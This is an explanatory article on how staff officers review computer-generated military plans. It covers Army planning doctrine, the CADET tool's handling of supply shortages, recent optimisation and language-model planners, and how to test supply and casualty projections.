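# Human review of machine-generated military plans

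## What a military plan contains and who checks it

In human review of machine-generated military plans, staff officers check battle plans that a computer program has worked out in detail. One such program is CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, which contractors built for the US Army around 2000. It turned a commander's outline of 2 to 20 tasks into a schedule of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) reproduces one of its displays, a table of the fuel, ammunition, weapons and personnel that each unit will have left as the battle goes on. Some of the ammunition cells are red and black, marking a shortage that the program left in its finished plan. Kott and colleagues note in the caption that "without human intervention" the affected unit will become critically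 low on ammunition.

What an officer can do about those cells depends on the Army's planning procedure, which is older than the software.

### From a mission to an order

The U.S. Army plans in seven steps, which its *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) sets out in detail. A headquarters receives a mission and analyses it. Its staff then develops courses of action, works through how each would play out against the enemy, compares them, asks the commander to choose one, and writes the order.

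A course of action is one candidate way to carry out the mission. It begins as a map sketch showing boundaries, objectives and axes of advance, with a short statement of who does what, when, where and why. Kott and colleagues write that the commander usually supplies at least three courses of action, whereas in the Army's guide the staff draws them up under the commander's direction. Planners consider supply only roughly at this stage, and Kott and colleagues describe the outline as mostly movements and objectives, feasible "on the surface".

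The staff works out the detail of a plan in course of action analysis, also called wargaming, by playing the plan forward in turns. If the friendly side is attacking, it states its action for the turn, the intelligence officer responds as the enemy, and the friendly side adjusts. The session leader then decides what happened, often using a calculator that estimates casualties from each side's strength. Logistics planners bring fuel and ammunition consumption rates that match the length of the turn, such as six-hour rates for a six-hour turn. A staff working by hand would normally discover at this stage that a unit runs out of something.

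Wargaming a plan is slow. The Army allows a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting position, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each turn after that. A brigade's turn covers six to eight hours of fighting, so testing one course of action against one enemy plan for four turns takes two and a half to three hours and covers a day or a little more. For a division, with 12,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 weapons, Kott and colleagues estimate that the work usually takes three or four people two to eight hours.

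Human planners also make mistakes, and their finished plans can contain shortages. Ground, Kott and Budd, in *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations*, list the common mistakes: leaving resources idle, promising support from units that are out of range, and committing more resources than the force has. Officers who wanted drones to watch a target continuously, for instance, tended to leave out the time each aircraft needs for refuelling and maintenance.

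After the analysis, the staff scores the courses of action against criteria the commander has approved and recommends one. The Army warns that a simple ranking can make one gallon of fuel count the same as one casualty. The commander picks a course of action, alters it or rejects them all, and states how much risk is acceptable. A risk that might endanger the higher headquarters' mission needs the higher commander's approval. The written statement of the chosen course of action becomes the core of the order, and its sketch becomes the basis of the order's map overlay. Before the commander approves the order, the staff compares its attachments with the main text to catch gaps and contradictions. This checks consistency, so a plan that is short of shells can still pass if every attachment repeats the same wrong figure.

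### The synchronization matrix

Staffs record the analysis in a synchronization matrix, a table with time periods as columns and functions such as manoeuvre, fires and logistics as rows. Here is an invented example for a battalion attack supported by one artillery battery.

| | 0600–0800 | 0800–1000 | 1000–1200 | 1200–1400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manoeuvre** | 1st Battalion moves to its start line | 1st Battalion seizes the hill | 1st Battalion holds the hill against a counter-attack | 2nd Battalion passes through and advances |
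| **Fires** | Battery moves into range | Battery fires 250 rounds at the hill | Battery fires 250 rounds at the counter-attack | Battery fires 100 rounds ahead of 2nd Battalion |
| **Logistics** | Battery holds 400 rounds | Battery's stock falls to 150 rounds | No delivery | Trucks deliver 400 rounds |

Each row makes sense by itself, but the fires and logistics rows together show that the battery needs 250 rounds between 1000 and 1200 hours and has 150. The plan provides 800 rounds in total against a need of 600, but half of the 800 arrive too late.

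Real matrices are much larger. The Army's model matrix for a brigade has rows for each friendly battalion, enemy units, weather, civilian reaction, decision points and risks. It also splits every turn into action, reaction and counteraction. The Army advises staffs not to fill in the table beforehand because the cells depend on one another. After a change, staffs must update every related cell, and any cell they miss compounds the error.

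A matrix can also record a decision to accept a weakness. In a handmade example that Kott and colleagues reproduce, the row for the rear area contains the entry "Accept risk with no TCF", meaning that the staff had chosen to leave the rear without a tactical combat force, the unit that would deal with an enemy attack there. According to Kott and colleagues, the matrix is meant to establish whether the course of action is feasible, how likely it is to succeed, and where units must act together. Nobody expects the battle to follow the matrix exactly.

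### Five tests of a course of action

Army planners screen every course of action with five questions:

- **Feasible:** can the unit do it with the resources available?
- **Acceptable:** is it worth the cost or risk?
- **Suitable:** does it solve the problem, and is it legal and ethical?
- **Distinguishable:** does it differ significantly from the other candidates?
- **Complete:** does it cover the critical parts of the problem from start to finish?

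The Army has since moved its planning procedure into a dedicated manual, Field Manual 5-0, according to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. But the same five tests still appear as doctrine in *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025), an article by a retired major who has taught the procedure.

A plan with a supply shortage can fail the test of feasibility. Brender writes that a course of action is not feasible if it needs more resources than the unit has "or can get". The battery in the example therefore fails only if the trucks cannot come before 1000 and no neighbour can lend it shells, and the matrix alone does not show whether that is the case.

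Under Army guidance, staffs should reject a course of action that fails any of the tests, but they should not call one infeasible over a minor issue before making a proper effort to repair it. For a shortfall in fighting strength, the Army suggests three remedies: asking higher headquarters for more, asking whether the commander will accept risk in a low-priority part of the operation, or carrying out tasks one after another instead of at the same time. The same remedies would work for a shortage of ammunition. If the commander accepts the risk, the question changes from feasibility to acceptability, and the staff has to say whether holding the hill is worth the chance that the guns run out of ammunition halfway through the counter-attack.

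### Who keeps the figures

The feasibility test depends on the accuracy of the numbers it takes from running estimates. A running estimate is a staff section's continuous assessment of whether the current operation is going as the commander intends and whether the force can support the next planned operations. It contains facts and assumptions, the state of friendly units up to two levels below, enemy activity, civil considerations, and the section's conclusions and recommendations.

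*Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2* (Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, 2024), a Center for Army Lessons Learned paper on large-scale combat operations, found that staffs often neglect to draw conclusions from their data. They brief a percentage of combat power or the amount of a supply and assume the commander can decide from that. A commander can act on "The battery cannot cover the hill after 1000 unless the trucks leave early" but not on "Battery at 38 per cent" alone. Likewise, a red cell in CADET's table is only a data point until somebody works out what the unit will be unable to do.

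Several staff sections are responsible for the figures in a plan. The United States Institute of Peace's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations* lists the sections in battalions and brigades as S1 for personnel, S2 for intelligence, S3 for plans and operations, and S4 for logistics, including supply and ammunition. S4 also handles fuel, which is a class of supply. Where a general commands, the sections use the letter G instead of S. During course of action analysis, the personnel section provides casualty estimates with the surgeon's help. The logistics section compares what each course of action requires with what is available and recommends how to close any gap.

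Ammunition involves more than one staff section. In an artillery battalion, according to The Company Leader's *Ammunition Management* (2021), the batteries report the rounds they hold and have fired to both the logistics side and the fire direction centre, which controls the guns. The S4 and the fire direction officer then forecast together how many rounds the battalion will need beyond the current operation. An officer who doubts an ammunition figure in a plan may therefore have to question both of them, as well as the S3, whose scheme of manoeuvre created the demand.

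### Planning software and its present use

Programs that produce plans fall into three broad kinds, and they go wrong in different ways.

CADET is rule-based. Its developers, who began work in 1996, wrote rules that break a large task into smaller ones. Laying a minefield with artillery, for example, becomes a move into firing range, a resupply if stocks are too low, and the firing itself. The commander still supplies the strategy. Kott and colleagues chose this approach partly because officers could follow it, but it meant they could not claim the resulting plan was the best one. The rules may work poorly in situations the developers did not foresee.

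Search and optimisation programs generate many alternatives and keep those that score well. FOX-GA, a contemporary of CADET, generated courses of action with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the better candidates. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA joined the two programs so that FOX-GA could generate courses of action and CADET could fill in the detail. Kott and colleagues considered game-theoretic search for CADET itself but decided against it, because it is hard to keep a program that devises its own strategy to the commander's strategy. A reviewer of an optimised plan should ask what the score left out, because a plan can score well and still use far too much ammunition if the score ignores it.

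A language model drafts a plan as text, using patterns learned in training. Unless somebody connects it to a separate calculation tool, it does not reliably subtract the rounds fired from the rounds held, and a supply figure in the draft may not have been calculated.

Public sources give only a rough idea of how many staffs use such software. CADET went to DARPA and to Army battle laboratories at Fort Leavenworth and Fort Huachuca, all experimental settings. In 2020 the Army still listed the shortage of tools and expertise as a drawback of computer modelling in course of action analysis.

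By June 2026 two of the most senior US commanders were describing AI as part of their planning. They gave a joint interview for DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI*. General Randall Reed leads US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment around the world. He said AI lets his command produce options sooner for Admiral Richard Correll of US Strategic Command, who can then develop his own scheme of manoeuvre faster. Reed's staff also uses AI to predict weather and sea states, which helps them judge when to speed up or reroute traffic. Correll, whose command manages the nuclear arsenal, said it would "maintain a human-in-the-loop for decision-making" in nuclear matters.

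These are commanders' descriptions of their own programmes. Neither man said in the interview how many plans the software contributes to, what kind of software it is, or how the staff checks the options. Correll's assurance is about who decides, but a person can choose between three logistics options without checking the fuel figures in any of them.

### What a reviewer does

Besides choosing between options, a reviewer has to find a fault, judge whether it matters, and then either change the plan or accept the risk. In the invented matrix, the fault is the missing 100 rounds. Whether they matter depends on things outside the table, such as how likely the counter-attack is and whether the battalion's own mortars could make up the difference. If they do matter, a planner can send the trucks earlier or delay the attack. CADET's users could edit the detailed plan directly, change the outline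 and run the program again, or leave the fault in place. Kott and colleagues imagine a user responding to a broken limit with "I am willing to accept this risk in this particular situation."

A reviewer cannot always decide how to resolve a problem in the plan. The logistics officer can find a shortage and recommend a fix, and the operations officer can revise the plan, but the commander decides how much risk the force will take. A reviewer who finds a serious shortage and cannot remove it must therefore report it, along with its likely consequence, before the commander approves the plan.

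## How planning software finishes a plan with a shortage left in it

CADET leaves shortages in finished plans because its designers chose to allow them. The program builds a plan in small steps, checks certain limits at each step, and continues when it cannot meet one of them.

### Building the plan

CADET receives the commander's outline as data. According to Kott and colleagues, a typical outline contains 5 to 50 units, 50 to 500 map features such as boundaries and routes, the main tasks of both sides, and 2 to 20 time limits that link the tasks. The program turns this into a detailed plan by repeating a cycle:

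1. It picks a task with a tight time window or a high priority.
2. If the task is too broad to schedule, the program expands it with a rule written for that kind of task. The rule projects where the units will be and what they will have left, lists the units that could do the job, finds a route, and adds the smaller tasks involved.
3. It narrows the time windows of all the tasks linked to the new ones.
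4. It takes a task that is ready to schedule, assigns it to a suitable unit that is free, and records the supplies and losses the task will cost.
5. It starts again, until no task remains to expand or schedule.

The program adds about 10 to 20 tasks at a time, or roughly 5 per cent of the finished plan. Kott and colleagues found that much larger or smaller batches gave worse plans. A batch of this size lets the program take account of earlier choices without fixing too many later ones in advance. For routes, the program uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding the path through a network with the lowest total penalty, where penalties can reflect slow going or exposure to the enemy.

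Step 3 works by finding where time windows overlap. Suppose one battalion must start seizing a hill 30 minutes to two hours before another starts securing it. If the second battalion can start between 0900 and 1000, the first must start between 0700 and 0930. If the first battalion cannot be ready before 0800, its window shrinks to 0800–0930. If it cannot be ready before 1000, no start time satisfies both limits and the plan has an infeasibility. Timing conflicts like this were by far the most common infeasibilities in CADET's plans. Others were insufficient supplies and unfavourable force ratios in combat.

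A supply shortage can enter the plan at step 4. The printed scheduling routine checks whether the task would end inside its time window and whether the unit is free during that period, but not whether the unit has enough ammunition. At 1000, the battery in the earlier invented matrix has 150 rounds left and a task that needs 250. It is free and can finish by 1200, so the routine would assign it the task and then subtract 250 rounds. The shortage would appear only after that assignment.

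If the first suitable unit is busy, the routine tries the next. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016) report in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* that when the program cannot find a solution without over-committing a unit, it marks the affected task "questionable" and goes on planning. This lets the user accept or correct the problem later, with more of the plan in view.

CADET does account for supply elsewhere. Expansion rules can add a delivery, and the program models the movement of supply vehicles between the rear and the fighting units. That journey gets longer as an attack advances, and when it becomes too long to support the planned operations, the program prompts the planner to move the supply base forward. If the base cannot move in time, the program identifies how the reduced support will restrict the fighting unit. A planner who gets that prompt learns the cause of a shortage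 as well as its size.

### Why CADET does not go back

When a plan becomes infeasible, many planning programs backtrack, which means they undo earlier decisions and try others. Suppose one battery can reach both a bridge and the site of a planned minefield, while a second can reach only the bridge. If the program assigns the bridge to the first battery, no available battery can lay the minefield. A program that backtracks would give the bridge to the second battery and free the first for the minefield. CADET, with a few minor exceptions, keeps the earlier assignment, completes the plan and highlights the conflict for the user.

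Speed was part of the reason. Kott and colleagues had planned a more elaborate search for scheduling, but replaced it with simple rules that ran faster and gave results users found easier to understand. They also rejected SIPE-2, an existing planning program that could repair plans, because it did not combine scheduling and enemy reactions closely enough. But their main reasons concerned the people who would use CADET.

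Users often resolved infeasibilities with knowledge the program lacked. The battery that is 100 rounds short might borrow them from a neighbour whose commander has already agreed to help, and no search through CADET's rules would find that remedy. But the program already has all the information it needs to resolve the conflict over the bridge by swapping the batteries. Leaving such routine repairs to a human planner takes time away from the problems that need human knowledge.

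Users might also prefer to accept a plan that breaks a limit. Kott and colleagues observe that when both sides do everything they can to win, the solution often lies right at the limits. A program that discarded every attack with an unfavourable strength ratio would discard some attacks worth making. This argument is weaker for ammunition, because a battery without shells cannot fire, no matter how much risk the commander accepts.

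The designers wanted users to see the whole plan before repairing it, because a delay to one task may not matter to the operation. But the rest of the plan can depend on the task that fails. The printed routines don't shorten a bombardment or weaken its effect when the shells run out, and the printed loss formula has no separate term for ammunition. So the plan shows the next battalion's advance as if the battery had fired all 250 rounds.

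The commander's outline may also make a plan infeasible. If the outline calls for three simultaneous attacks and the force has artillery for two, rearranging the details will not help, and CADET does not change the commander's strategy. If a program had tried many arrangements and failed, the planner would have some evidence that the outline was at fault. When CADET highlights a conflict, the cause could be an impossible outline or an unlucky early assignment, and the planner has to find out which.

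Kott and colleagues present these reasons as lessons from working with users. They report no comparison with a version of CADET that backtracked, so it is unclear how many infeasibilities backtracking would have removed. Its absence matters less because reruns are fast, and a planner can change the outline and have a new plan in 20 seconds. Users could also expand the plan about ten tasks at a time and correct it along the way, but they typically did this only a few times before they trusted the program and let it run to the end.

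CADET fills in the later tasks even after it finds a shortage, so the plan looks complete but may not be executable. A planner who overlooks the highlighting has little else to show that something is wrong, whereas a program that stopped at the first shortage would leave an obvious gap.

### A gap in the printed resupply rule

Kott and colleagues detail one expansion rule for laying a minefield with artillery. The rule moves the unit into range, then compares the unit's ammunition and fuel with what the task requires.

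| Ammunition | Fuel | What the printed rule orders |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Full resupply |
| Enough | Low | Refuelling only |
| Low | Enough | Nothing |
| Enough | Enough | Nothing |

The third row is a mistake, at least as printed. The description that accompanies the rule calls for a delivery whenever the unit needs more ordnance, whatever its fuel level. Under the rule itself, a battery with full fuel tanks and no mines would move into range and receive its firing task without a delivery. The scheduling routine would then find the battery free and subtract mines the battery does not have. The resource table might show the shortage afterwards, but the plan would contain nothing to fix it.

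Checking ammunition first would prevent the shortage. If ammunition is low, the rule should order a full resupply. If ammunition is sufficient but fuel is low, it should order fuel.

The published listing is pseudocode, simplified for human readers, and the running program may have worked differently. Other parts of the minefield example are inconsistent too. The description gives the task high priority when it belongs to the main effort, but the printed priority routine gives it medium priority unless the artillery comes from the division. The resupply rule also times the delivery to finish shortly before the unit's move, although a unit already in range does not need to move. The listing therefore does not prove that CADET ever sent out a battery without mines.

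Still, even a small error like this could affect every plan that used the rule. CADET also let users without programming skills add rules or overwrite them in the field, so new errors could enter after the software was delivered. A tester could easily catch the original error by giving a unit plenty of fuel and no ammunition, running the program, and checking whether the plan includes a delivery.

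### An enemy that reacts once

CADET uses the same expansion rules to plan the enemy's moves. Planners enter the enemy actions they expect, and the program plans both sides in parallel. It also adds enemy reactions, using the pattern of action, reaction and counteraction from manual wargaming.

Kott and colleagues illustrate this with a forward passage of lines, in which one brigade advances through another's positions and both are vulnerable to artillery. If the rule finds enemy artillery within range, it adds an enemy bombardment that begins 15 to 30 minutes before the passage. A separate rule for the bombardment adds a search for the enemy guns and counter-battery fire, meaning artillery fire against the enemy's artillery. Both begin when the bombardment does, because a commander who expects it will have the response ready. The program reserves units and time for the search and counter-battery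 fire and counts the ammunition they will use.

The chain then stops. Kott and colleagues found that going further added detail without making the plan more useful, since nobody could know whether the earlier reactions would happen. But stopping there also leaves out real demands on a unit. Ground and colleagues point out that after artillery fires, it must be ready to move or expect fire in return. In the passage example, the friendly guns fire in the third step, so the program does not cover how the enemy's remaining guns might respond. The planner has to allow for any move the friendly guns make to escape that response.

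A more serious problem arises when the enemy would never react the way CADET has chosen. A rule can select among several reactions based on the state of the battlefield, but the program does not play out each one to see which would serve the enemy best. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that a rule may pick a reaction that is highly vulnerable to a counteraction. An intelligent enemy would probably avoid such a reaction, and then "a large portion of the plan becomes erroneous".

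Suppose CADET's plan has the enemy's only battery open fire at 0745. Friendly guns reply with 200 rounds and destroy it by 0800, and the brigade then advances across open ground while the guns move forward behind it. A sensible enemy commander might instead keep the battery hidden and shell the brigade at 0900, when the friendly guns are on the road and cannot reply. The plan has set aside 200 rounds for an exchange of fire that never happens, and it includes no response to the later bombardment. The program flags no problem because every unit in the plan arrives on time with enough ammunition and no limit is broken.

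Officers may not notice this kind of error from how the plan looks. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) reports that the judges in CADET's trials never felt that the program paid too little attention to the enemy, but it calls the program's apparent foresight "largely an illusion". CADET works backwards from the key events in the commander's outline, so its plans contain preparations made long before they are needed. It does not look ahead or reason about deception. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether this enemy would really react in each way the plan assumes, and what else in the plan depends on that reaction.

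### Programs that reject or rank plans

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent research system that instead sends faulty plans back for repair. Language models draft an air attack in which fighters suppress the air defences while bombers strike a command centre. A separate rule-based check then tests whether the plan breaks any limits on resources, timing or the order of actions. If it does, the system sends the details back to the language model, which repairs the faulty part of the plan.

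This system tracks ammunition, and its scoring counts ammunition used and aircraft lost. The quantities Huang and colleagues list do not include fuel. Each simulated battle lasts at most 20 seconds, so the check offers little evidence about supply over a day of fighting.

A plan that respects all the limits can still fail against the enemy. Huang and colleagues tested the same plans against different simulated opponents. Plans drafted by the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the harder scenario succeeded in every run against an opponent controlled by another language model, GLM-5, but in 53 per cent of runs against an opponent trained to predict the attackers' movements. Plans from the full system succeeded in 61 per cent of runs against the trained opponent, averaged over an easy and a hard scenario. Reviewers therefore need to know which opponent a plan was tested against to interpret its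 success rate.

Another approach is to generate many options, simulate them, and rank the results. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program, built at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The program places up to 16 platoons in 14 areas to stop an advancing enemy force, with about two billion billion possible arrangements. It starts with 256 varied arrangements, then alters and recombines the better ones. For ten platoons, it evaluates about 4,500 arrangements in under eight minutes. The score gives most weight to keeping the enemy from breaking through, then to preserving friendly strength, and then to destroying enemy strength.

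The model that Schubert and colleagues describe does not include ammunition or fuel. A platoon loses combat value as it takes losses, but it never runs out of shells. The simulation also ignores terrain and weather, and the enemy platoons follow fixed routes.

Leaving supplies out of the simulation matters most when the defence has little to spare. In the Swedish scenario, the defenders needed at least seven platoons to stop the attacking force of 16, and even with seven, only two of 51 groups of similar arrangements contained a winning one. If one of the seven platoons ran out of ammunition before the final fight, the defenders would be close to the six-platoon case, in which even the best arrangement the program found did not stop the enemy. The ranking does not reflect this risk because platoons in the simulation cannot run short of supplies.

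*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a similar process for a future South Korean system. AI would generate the feasible courses of action, simulate them against the enemy's likely plan, and recommend the one most likely to succeed. The system would have to take sustainment into account, which includes fuel and ammunition. It would compare courses of action on criteria that include the probability of success, expected damage and reliability. A shortage would therefore affect the recommendation only if it lowered the chance of success or increased the damage in the simulation.

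Optimisation programs have done well on narrow problems. Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* that optimisation typically planned air missions better than reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. But an optimised answer applies only to the situation that somebody entered, so if the supply trucks break down an hour later, a planner has to run the program again with new figures.

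*Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Norris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses optimisation to choose where to station aircraft, munitions and support before a conflict begins, a decision that comes before the battle plan. The program does not exceed any location's capacity. Unlike CADET, it repeatedly revises its own choices to account for how the enemy would respond. It proposes a placement, estimates what an enemy who observed the placement would target, and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

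It treats supply much more simply. A resupply adds two units of an asset at a fixed cost, and the program does not model separate stocks of fuel and ammunition or trucks that could arrive late. When a person makes the final choice, the program presents the three best placements with reasons for each. All three stay within the capacity limits, but this does not show that a base could keep its aircraft fuelled and armed.

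### What a hard limit hides

A hard limit is one the program may never break. It protects planners from some infeasible plans but can hide how close a rejected plan came to working. Suppose an optimisation program receives the battery example as four hard limits: the battery starts with 400 rounds, the attack on the hill needs 250, the defence against the counter-attack needs another 250, and no delivery can arrive before 1200. No plan can satisfy all four. The program may report only that the problem is infeasible or, if it is allowed to change the tasks, return a plan with less artillery fire. Either way, the planner may never learn that 100 more rounds would have made the original plan feasible.

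Optimisation specialists can recover this information, for example by finding the smallest set of conflicting limits. *OptiChat* (2025), which describes a language-model assistant for people who use optimisation models, defines this as a set of limits that cannot all hold, although any smaller part of the set can. The battery's four limits form such a set, so removing any one of them makes the plan possible. Each removal suggests a remedy, such as bringing the trucks forward or calling off the fire on the counter-attack.

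Another method adds a slack variable, which allows a limit to give way by a measured amount. If *s* is the number of extra rounds the battery needs before the delivery, then

250 + 250 ≤ 400 + *s*.

The smallest value of *s* that works is 100. The logistics officer now has a specific number of shells to look for.

The smallest change to a plan's figures is not always the best one. Finding 100 extra rounds and cutting 100 rounds from the defence of the hill would both remove the shortage, but the second could lose the hill. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) similarly criticises existing repair methods, most of which look for a minimal adjustment and often overlook the user's preferences and the original objectives.

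Some software now attempts the repair by itself. *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) presents a tool that turns descriptions of business problems into optimisation models. If the result is infeasible, the tool reports this to a language model, which revises the code and tries again, up to a set number of times. This helps when the language model has added a false limit by mistake, but if the conflict is real, the revision could remove a limit that matters and return a plan that appears feasible. The tool can save the code, so a specialist could check for such a change, but a staff officer reading only the final summary might miss it.

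Planners also need to know where each limit came from. If a cautious estimate of ammunition use is entered as a hard limit, the software rules out plans that exceed it, just as it would if the ammunition had actually run out. The Swedish program has a similar rule for movement. If a friendly platoon meets the enemy before reaching its assigned area, the program treats the move as illegal, removes the platoon from the simulation and heavily penalises the arrangement. A commander might be willing to fight on the road to reach a better position, but the program is unlikely to rank arrangements that require this among its best options.

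## How supply use and battle losses are projected, and which figures to test

A shortage shown in a finished plan is a forecast, and its reliability depends on the figures used to calculate it. Planning software projects supplies with simple bookkeeping that a reviewer can repeat on paper, but the formulas it uses to project battle losses are much harder to check.

### The supply balance

For each supply a unit carries, the software repeats one calculation:

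next stock = present stock − (use rate × duration) + deliveries

Suppose a battalion has 60 per cent of its fuel, uses 3 percentage points an hour, and becomes critically short at 40 per cent. It will use the 20 points in between in 20 ÷ 3 hours, or 6 hours 40 minutes. If it uses fuel 50 per cent faster, at 4.5 points an hour, it becomes critically short in about 4 hours 27 minutes.

The battalion now has a six-hour task, with a fuel delivery due at the end. The plan shows 42 per cent just before the delivery. The table shows how far each figure can move on its own before the battalion reaches 40 per cent.

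| Figure | In the plan | Value that brings fuel down to 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 60 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Use rate | 3 points an hour | 3.33 points an hour |
| Task length | 6 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Delivery time | 6 hours after the start | 6 hours 40 minutes after the start |

A reviewer should start with the opening stock because it has little room for error and is the easiest figure to check. Stock reports go out of date. If the battalion reported 60 per cent two hours ago and has been moving since, it now has 54 per cent and will reach the critical level in 4 hours 40 minutes, well before the task ends.

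The use rate is the next figure to test. An 11 per cent increase would cause a shortage here, and a detour or soft ground could add that much. The task could overrun by 40 minutes, or the delivery could be 40 minutes late, without causing a shortage, provided the battalion keeps burning fuel at the same rate while it waits.

Errors that are harmless on their own can also add up. An opening stock of 59 per cent leaves the battalion with 41 per cent after six hours, and a use rate of 3.2 points an hour leaves it with 40.8 per cent. Both errors together leave it with 39.8 per cent.

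The order of testing will differ in other plans. For each figure, the reviewer needs to compare how large an error would cause a shortage with how large an error is likely. If a battery's shells have just been counted but the number of targets is uncertain, the reviewer should test the use rate first.

### Rates that depend on the task

An hourly rate suits fuel better than ammunition. In Kott and colleagues' minefield example, CADET multiplies the number of aiming points by the number of rounds each one needs, a number that depends on how dense the minefield must be. It then divides the total by the number of guns and their rate of fire to find how long the task will take.

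Suppose a minefield needs 240 rounds. Six guns each firing two rounds a minute would finish in 20 minutes, and four guns would need 30. CADET calculates fuel and routine ammunition use from elapsed time, so using four guns raises both by half, even though the minefield still takes 240 rounds. To test the 240-round figure, a reviewer should check the minefield's intended purpose, because the program derives the density from it.

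CADET's resource display suggests a coarser method for other fighting. One unit's antitank missiles, mortar rounds and 25-millimetre shells all fall together from 96 to 79 per cent. A unit fighting tanks would probably use up its missiles faster than its mortar rounds, so a reviewer should ask whether the software applies one rate to several kinds of ammunition.

A use rate can also leave out some of the work a mission requires. CADET's developers first modelled drones with flat rates for what the aircraft consumed, then worked with the Army's laboratory at Fort Huachuca to break a mission into readying, launching and positioning each drone. The detailed model showed what it takes to watch a target continuously. Ground and colleagues report that users had generally planned separate missions, and few had considered the full demands of continuous coverage, such as time for refuelling and maintenance.

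Leaving out refuelling and maintenance time can lead a planner to assign too few aircraft. Suppose a drone can watch a target for three hours, spends two hours travelling there and back, and needs three hours of refuelling and maintenance. Its full cycle is eight hours, so watching the target continuously takes 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7 drones, which rounds up to three. A planner who counts only flight time gets 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, and assigns two. The target then goes unwatched for two hours in every eight.

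The developers' experts also misjudged the demand for drones. They predicted that commanders would mainly use them to confirm what they already knew or suspected, but younger officers used them as a primary source of intelligence. Ground and colleagues attribute the error to the older generation's experience with Army aircraft that bad weather often grounded. They don't report how many officers made either mistake, so the case can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

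### Planned and actual supply in Iraq

The 2003 invasion of Iraq exposed errors in official planning figures. Lynch, Drew and colleagues found in *Improving Agile Combat Support for the U.S. Air Force* that planners' assumptions for allocating munitions, war reserves and personnel did not match operational demands, and that shortages followed. They recommended updating the planning factors to match current consumption.

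The Army's difficulties were more with deliveries. Its 3rd Infantry Division advanced 400 miles from Kuwait to Baghdad in 21 days. The division wrote in its after-action report that many units ran dangerously low on ammunition, fuel and water, particularly during a pause at a position called Objective Rams. The ammunition shortages were especially troubling and occurred despite the division's meticulous planning, according to Government Executive's *Logistics woes plagued Army division during, after Iraq war* (2003).

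Army general Jack Stultz gave a more favourable account in Stars and Stripes' *Army says supplies were never more than a day behind in Iraq*. He said the force "never ran out of fuel and food", although some deliveries reached forward units on their last day of supply.

These accounts can both be true, because a force can have plenty of fuel in the theatre but too little with the units at the front. In *Sustainment of Army forces in Operation Iraqi Freedom*, Peltz (2005) concluded that fuel supplies remained relatively robust but recorded a shortage of trucks for dry cargo, which includes ammunition. A missing truck reduces deliveries in the supply balance even if the use rate and opening stock are right. A reviewer should therefore find out which trucks will make a planned delivery and what else they must carry that day.

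### CADET's loss formula

Battle losses are harder to project than fuel because they depend on what the enemy does. CADET uses a formula adapted from the work of Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel who estimated casualties from the records of past battles. For an attack, the program first compares the two sides:

*R* = (defender's strength × terrain factor × defender's posture factor) ÷ attacker's strength

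It then projects the share of its people that each side will lose:

attacker's loss = *K* × attacker's posture factor × task factor × *R*⁰·⁴¹

defender's loss = *K* × defender's posture factor × *R*⁻⁰·⁴¹

As the defender gets stronger, the attacker's losses rise and the defender's fall. To project losses of weapons and vehicles, the program multiplies each personnel loss by another constant, *c*. The next table defines the factors and shows how doubling one of them changes the projected losses.

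| Factor | Meaning | Attacker's loss | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K* | Overall scale of losses | Doubles | Doubles |
| Attacker's strength | Strength of the attacking unit when the task starts | Falls 25% | Rises 33% |
| Defender's strength | Combined strength of all the units under attack when the task starts | Rises 33% | Falls 25% |
| Terrain factor | How much the ground helps the defender | Rises 33% | Falls 25% |
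| Attacker's posture factor | How the attacker is fighting | Doubles | No change |
| Defender's posture factor | How the defender is fighting, such as from prepared positions | Rises 33% | Rises 51% |
| Task factor | An adjustment to the attacker's losses for the kind of task | Doubles | No change |

Doubling the estimate of enemy strength raises projected attacker losses by only about a third, because 2⁰·⁴¹ is 1.33. The estimate would have to be multiplied by more than five to double the projected losses. The choice of posture or task can matter more. If a planner describes a prepared attack as a hasty one, the error in that factor carries through to the result in full, because the exponent doesn't apply to it.

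The enemy's strength matters even when a change in it has little effect on projected losses. If an attacker expects to outnumber the defender three to one but meets twice the expected force, the advantage falls to three to two. The attack may then fail, even though the formula raises projected losses by only a third.

The defender's posture factor multiplies the defender's strength in *R*, so a higher value should mean a stronger position. But it also multiplies the defender's loss directly, and the net effect is that a better-protected defender loses more. Kott and colleagues may have used one name for two different sets of values when they simplified the program for publication. To find out, a tester could move a defending unit from open ground into prepared positions and check whether its projected losses fall.

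The formula also gives every defending unit the same percentage loss, whether it is strong or weak. It has no term for how long the attack lasts, although Ground and colleagues write that limiting an attack's aim changes both its duration and its losses.

### Officers' expectations and the 1991 Gulf War

Ground and colleagues found that Dupuy's method gave results that users did not expect, so they convened panels of serving and retired officers and changed the equations and coefficients to match the panels' judgement.

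The developers adjusted the formula until officers found its projected losses reasonable. This made the projections more believable to the people who would use them, and it may also have helped the formula account for things that old battle records miss, such as the effect of newer weapons. But the formula will repeat any error the officers share, so another officer's approval adds little evidence that the projections are accurate. Neither Kott and colleagues nor Ground and colleagues report a test of the revised formula against real battles.

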